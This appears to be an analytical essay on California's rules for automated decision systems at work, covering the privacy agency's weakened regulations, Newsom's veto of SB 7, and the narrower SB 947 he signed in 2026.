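The privacy agency's rules protect consumers as well as workers. California created the agency under a 2018 privacy law and Proposition 24, which voters approved in 2020. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* points out that Proposition 24 directed the agency to write rules on people's rights to access information about automated decision-making and to opt out of it. Johnson reported in June 2024 that the agency was considering rules that would let job applicants and workers see the data employers collect on them, and opt out or request human review.

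One early version of the agency's definition of automated decision-making covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. Advocates objected that companies could just claim their tools didn't do that, KQED reported, and Vinhcent Le, a board member who had helped develop the first draft, feared "a big loophole." The final definition is much narrower. It covers technology that makes significant decisions about people without human involvement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025).

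The board made its main cuts to the draft rules in the spring of 2025. On 4 April it narrowed key definitions and dropped limits on using personal data for targeted advertising and AI training, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). It approved the weaker draft unanimously around the start of May. Johnson covered that vote in a story that Jefferson Public Radio ran as *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025). The draft no longer required businesses to assess the risks before using profiles of people's online activity to target advertisements, and it no longer contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

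In August, Johnson wrote that the agency had voted "last month" to weaken its rules. The board had already weakened them, as Johnson's May story correctly reported, before it voted 5 to 0 on 24 July to adopt them. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reported that the board made no further significant changes after the public comment period ended on 2 June.

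He attributed the retreat to pressure from business groups, lawmakers and Newsom, who said the rules would be expensive, could stifle innovation and would usurp the Legislature's authority. Board member Alastair Mactaggart gave direct evidence that pressure mattered when he said at the April meeting that if the rules passed, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties." Le and the executive director, Ashkan Soltani, who Johnson wrote were seen as pro-consumer, had also left in the preceding months. Newsom's part is less clear, because the board had already made its first cuts when he wrote to the agency later in April, urging it not to go "beyond its mandate."

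The business side argued that a regulation is valid only within the authority the underlying law gives. CalChamber (2025) told the agency in February that voters had limited its role to protecting privacy and had not asked it to regulate AI more broadly. The agency maintained in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, that its definitions were within its authority and served consumers' privacy. The agency has the better case on automated decisions, since Proposition 24 mentions them by name. The objection is probably stronger against the limits on AI training that the board dropped.

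Nearly 30 unions, digital rights and privacy groups had written to the agency in April urging it to keep regulating AI. Supporters of stronger rules told Johnson that employers could now avoid the rules by claiming that a tool only advises a human. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said each draft had been weaker than the last. Brandie Nonnecke, a board member who voted for the May changes, worried that companies would be "writing the exam by which they're graded" if they helped decide what a risk assessment looks like.

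The state's Office of Administrative Law gave final approval in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs* (2025). By December 2026, the Civil Rights Council's rules had been in force for 14 months, and the privacy agency's deadline for automated decisions was weeks away. After that deadline, the supermarket will have to notify applicants if the score alone decides who gets an interview. It probably won't have to if a recruiter considers each score and makes the final choice. The civil rights rules apply in both cases.

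## The "No Robo Bosses" bills, from veto to law

The agency rules do little for an employee fired because a program wrongly marked her as slow. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Stockton, tried to protect such workers with SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, and then with SB 947, which Newsom signed a year later. The new law requires a person to confirm the decision when software is the main reason for disciplining or firing an employee. It omits most of the other rights McNerney first proposed, such as the right to appeal.

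### SB 7 as first proposed

McNerney filed SB 7 in December 2024 and amended it on 6 March 2025 into the version the first committees considered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that covered almost every decision an employer makes about a worker, including hiring, pay, schedules and job tasks. "Workers" included job applicants and independent contractors. Employers would have had to explain decision-making software in writing 30 days before introducing it, and could not have relied primarily on it to hire, promote, discipline or fire anyone.

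The bill would also have banned some uses outright. Employers could not have used software to infer a worker's immigration status, health, political beliefs or emotional state, or to obtain data from the worker's nervous system. They also could not have used "predictive behavior analysis," which the bill defined broadly enough to cover a forecast of who was likely to quit. They could have used data about individuals to set pay only if they showed that differences in pay reflected the cost of the work, or that the data related directly to the job.

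The California Federation of Labor Unions, often called the California Labor Federation, sponsored the bill. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, told Johnson that employers should not be allowed to predict whether a worker is pregnant or what she thinks of her boss. "Bosses should have souls," she said in a statement that BenefitsPRO (2025) quoted. McNerney pointed to more than 550 "bossware" products on the market and warned that some had led to mistaken firings, though that figure doesn't measure how often such firings happen.

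In his August 2025 story for CalMatters, Johnson also cited an audit of workforce management software, which suggested that many of these tools use AI to determine pay, a practice that began with gig workers nearly a decade ago. Because the audit examined products, it is better evidence of what employers can buy than of how many people's pay depends on it. Veena Dubal, who co-wrote the audit, told Johnson that workers don't know about the technology, so requiring employers to disclose it was a critical first step. She hoped disclosure would eventually lead to a ban on algorithms that set pay, which would have gone further than even the March version of SB 7.

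### The cost dispute and the September amendments

Business groups objected most to the appeals. Encina Advisors (2025) predicted that the bill would lead to many appeals each year and make the typical firm less competitive. The California Chamber of Commerce posted the analysis on its website.

The state's estimate was less precise than Johnson's figure of "$600,000 or more" suggests. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), the Labor Commissioner expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that, which would pay for no more than "a few dozen" complaints a year. The committee's staff thought that number of complaints was probably too low for a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, and said enforcement could cost millions.

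State agencies would also have had to comply as employers. The staff could not estimate this cost, because nobody knew how many agencies used such systems. As an example, they calculated that if ten agencies hired two people at $150,000 each, the state would pay $3 million a year. Johnson correctly reported this part of the cost as unknown.

McNerney removed the appeals process, as he had promised. Johnson reported for CalMatters in September that late amendments had also removed the bans on predicting workers' political beliefs, emotional state or neural data. His story doesn't mention that workers could no longer sue, or that the ban on relying *primarily* on software to discipline or fire someone became a ban on relying *solely* on it. The last change may have mattered most in practice, because an employer could now rely almost entirely on software as long as a person took some part in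 the decision.

As passed on 11 and 12 September, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) still required employers to give workers notice 30 days before first using a system, keep a list of all the systems in use, and tell job applicants if software would play a part in hiring. Johnson's summary garbled another provision, on "annual requests" for data, which gave workers the right to ask once every 12 months for a copy of the data behind a decision to discipline or fire them.

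### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, which HR Dive quoted, he said he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." He also said the bill failed to address misuse directly and called its restrictions too broad. According to Mondaq, he worried about losing "a potentially valuable tool." The law firm Mintz reported in *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) that he considered the issue "partially covered" by the privacy agency's coming rules. According to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, he wanted to see how well those rules worked before enacting new laws.

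These reasons are close to the arguments business groups had made to him. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2025) argued that the bill targeted employers of every size and regulated even low-risk systems. State Senator Choi's *Veto Request* (2025) made the same complaint and also objected to covering independent contractors. After the veto, CalChamber (2025) thanked Newsom for hearing these concerns and called for "a thoughtful, targeted approach."

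Newsom's most convincing objection is to the notices. SB 7 exempted spam filters, calculators and databases, but required notice of any system that materially affected schedules or job tasks. A supermarket would probably have had to send its staff a separate written notice about a program that drafted the weekly shifts. A worker who receives many such notices may not read the one about software that can get her fired.

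The complaint about misuse is weaker, because SB 7 prohibited employers from using software to infer a worker's race, religion or disability, or to punish workers for exercising their legal rights, and both are misuses in the ordinary sense of the word. "Partially covered" was accurate, but the privacy agency's rules and the civil rights rules left a large gap. An employer could follow both and still fire someone over a wrong score, as long as a manager glanced at the score first.

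Newsom signed SB 947 three months before businesses had to comply with the privacy agency's new rules on automated decisions, though it would have been reasonable to wait for evidence about those rules.

### SB 947

According to the law firm Crowell, McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026 in response to the veto. The bill dropped the requirement for notice before use, which Johnson called "a nod to Newsom," but it was at first stronger in other ways than the bill Newsom had rejected. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the March 2026 version restored the ban on predictive behavior analysis, the limits on using individual data to set pay, and workers' right to sue. It also required an independent investigation whenever software helped with a decision to discipline or fire someone.

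All of those provisions were gone by the end of August. The right to sue disappeared first, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Later amendments changed "worker" to "employee," which excluded independent contractors, and replaced the right to a copy of one's data with a right to a description of it. The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 28 to 10 the next day.

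The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It has four main requirements:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee.
- If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
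- The employer must tell the employee in writing, along with the decision, that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result.
- On request, the employer must give the employee "a meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the system used.

The last three apply only if the employer relied *primarily* on the software, and the law doesn't define that word. An employer that calls a score one factor among several can claim that it owes the employee no corroboration, notice or data. The law makes this harder because once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on it, or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" where the rest of the law says "disciplinary or termination." Deactivation usually means shutting a gig worker out of an app,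 and the word looks like a leftover from earlier drafts. A court would probably read the clause to include firing, but an employer could argue that it doesn't.

Another small change in wording may matter to unions. SB 7 would have prohibited employers from using software to predict that workers would exercise their legal rights *or* to punish them for it. SB 947 prohibits them only from using it to "predict and take adverse action." So an employer could apparently use software to predict which employees might organize a union, as long as it didn't punish them and no other labor law forbids it. Dubal had warned Johnson about software that locates union organizers.

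The law might not cover a case that the Senate labor committee's staff described as "precisely" what the bill was meant to address. A man named Diallo was working in a Los Angeles skyscraper when his entry pass stopped working. The company's computers then locked him out, and two people escorted him from the building. His manager could do nothing. It took three weeks to discover that a previous manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. SB 947 covers only systems based on methods such as machine learning or data analytics, and the system that ended Diallo's contract seems to have simply acted on a missing renewal. He may also have been a contractor, and the final law excludes contractors.

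### A warehouse worker flagged for dismissal

Suppose the supermarket chain uses software to score its warehouse staff on speed and flag the slowest for dismissal. One employee's faulty scanner misses a third of the items he packs, so the software flags him, and his manager wants to fire him.

Under the March 2025 version of SB 7, he would have known about the software in advance, including how it measured his work and what could happen if he scored badly. Someone would have had to investigate independently before firing him. If the chain fired him anyway, he would have had 30 days to appeal and could have asked for his data and corrected it. The appeal would have gone to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and could overturn it, with an answer due within 14 business days. If he won, the chain would have had another 21 business days to correct the decision. He could also have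 sued for damages if the chain broke the rules.

The bill that reached Newsom would have given him advance notice too. The chain could have relied mainly on the flag, but a person would have had to review it along with any other relevant information. After his dismissal he could have obtained a year of his data, which might have made the missing scans obvious. He would have had no right to appeal. The notice was supposed to describe his right to correct his data, but the amended bill no longer gave him that right.

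SB 947 doesn't require anyone to tell the worker about the software beforehand. Existing law entitles him to a written description of any quota when he is hired, so he may know his target but not that software will flag him for missing it. If the chain relies mainly on the flag, a person must corroborate it. That person could watch him work or talk to his supervisor, and either would probably reveal the problem. But SB 947 also allows corroboration with the same data the software used. A reviewer who checked the flag against the scanner's faulty records would find that they match.

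He would then receive a notice saying that a person had confirmed the result. He could ask for a description of his data, but a summary of his average speed might not reveal the missing scans. He could not appeal or sue under SB 947, though he could complain to the Labor Commissioner. The commissioner may investigate and fine the chain $500 per violation, or take it to court. Public prosecutors may also take it to court. SB 947 says that the commissioner "may" enforce the rules, where SB 7 had said "shall." Even a thorough investigation might not get him his job back, because the chain could have followed every step and still fired him by mistake.

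### The unions' campaign and the September signings

The unions began pressing Newsom in public two days after McNerney introduced SB 947. On 4 February 2026, Gonzalez appeared at a press conference near the Capitol with Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, and the heads of four state federations, including those from Iowa and other states that vote early in presidential primaries or hope to. Johnson's story, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) republished, quotes Gonzalez doubting that union members would have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for Newsom if he ignored the technology taking their jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) independently reported the same threat.

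Johnson also described the pressure on the other side. California faced an $18 billion deficit and relied increasingly on tax revenue from AI. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students she "wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession." Tech companies were spending more on lobbying in Sacramento, but state records don't show how much they spent lobbying the governor. The union donations Johnson had reported in 2025 went to legislators, who passed SB 7, so Newsom was the unions' remaining obstacle.

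Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September along with several other labor bills. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes three of them:

- **SB 951** requires employers to disclose when AI or automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The information goes into the advance notice that state law already requires.
- **AB 1331** generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. A broader version, which also covered locker rooms and limited surveillance in break rooms, had failed in 2025.
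- **AB 1883** restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, two of the practices that SB 7 had stopped banning the previous September.

In 2025 the federation had also supported AB 1221, another workplace surveillance bill.

Johnson's story about the signings exists in two versions. He published the first while Newsom was still deciding on some bills, and Lost Coast Outpost preserves its headline, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). By the next day, Newsom had vetoed two health care bills, and Johnson counted seven wins out of nine. CalMatters changed "only some" to "most" in the headline, which fits the count better, but left "only some of the bills" in the photo caption. The vetoed bills were apparently SB 903, which would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and AB 2575, which would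 have protected health care workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation.

"Most of what it demanded" is still generous to Newsom. The nine bills were only those that reached him, and in February Gonzalez had said the federation would sponsor or support two dozen. The count also includes a weakened bill as a full win. In his first version, Johnson reported that the law on firing had lost an appeals process, the right to sue and its coverage of contractors. Gonzalez told him, "It should be a stronger bill." The appeals process had already been removed from SB 7 in September 2025, and the version of SB 947 that the labor committee considered had none, so Johnson seems to have combined the two bills' losses.

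Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center was more enthusiastic, calling it "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). She also said there were "literally no rules of the road" for how employers manage workers by algorithm, overlooking the civil rights rules that had been in force for a year.

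Newsom signed SB 947 after vetoing SB 7 and then hearing the unions' threat, but the bill had also changed a great deal. It no longer required notices about innocuous tools and, apart from a few banned uses, regulated only discipline and firing, so it met much of his stated objection to SB 7. His two vetoes under the same pressure show that the threat didn't decide everything. It may still have affected how readily he accepted the narrower bill, but nothing on the public record shows that it did. Johnson wrote that the signings "may also improve Newsom's odds" in his expected presidential bid, but did not claim that this was why Newsom signed. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.
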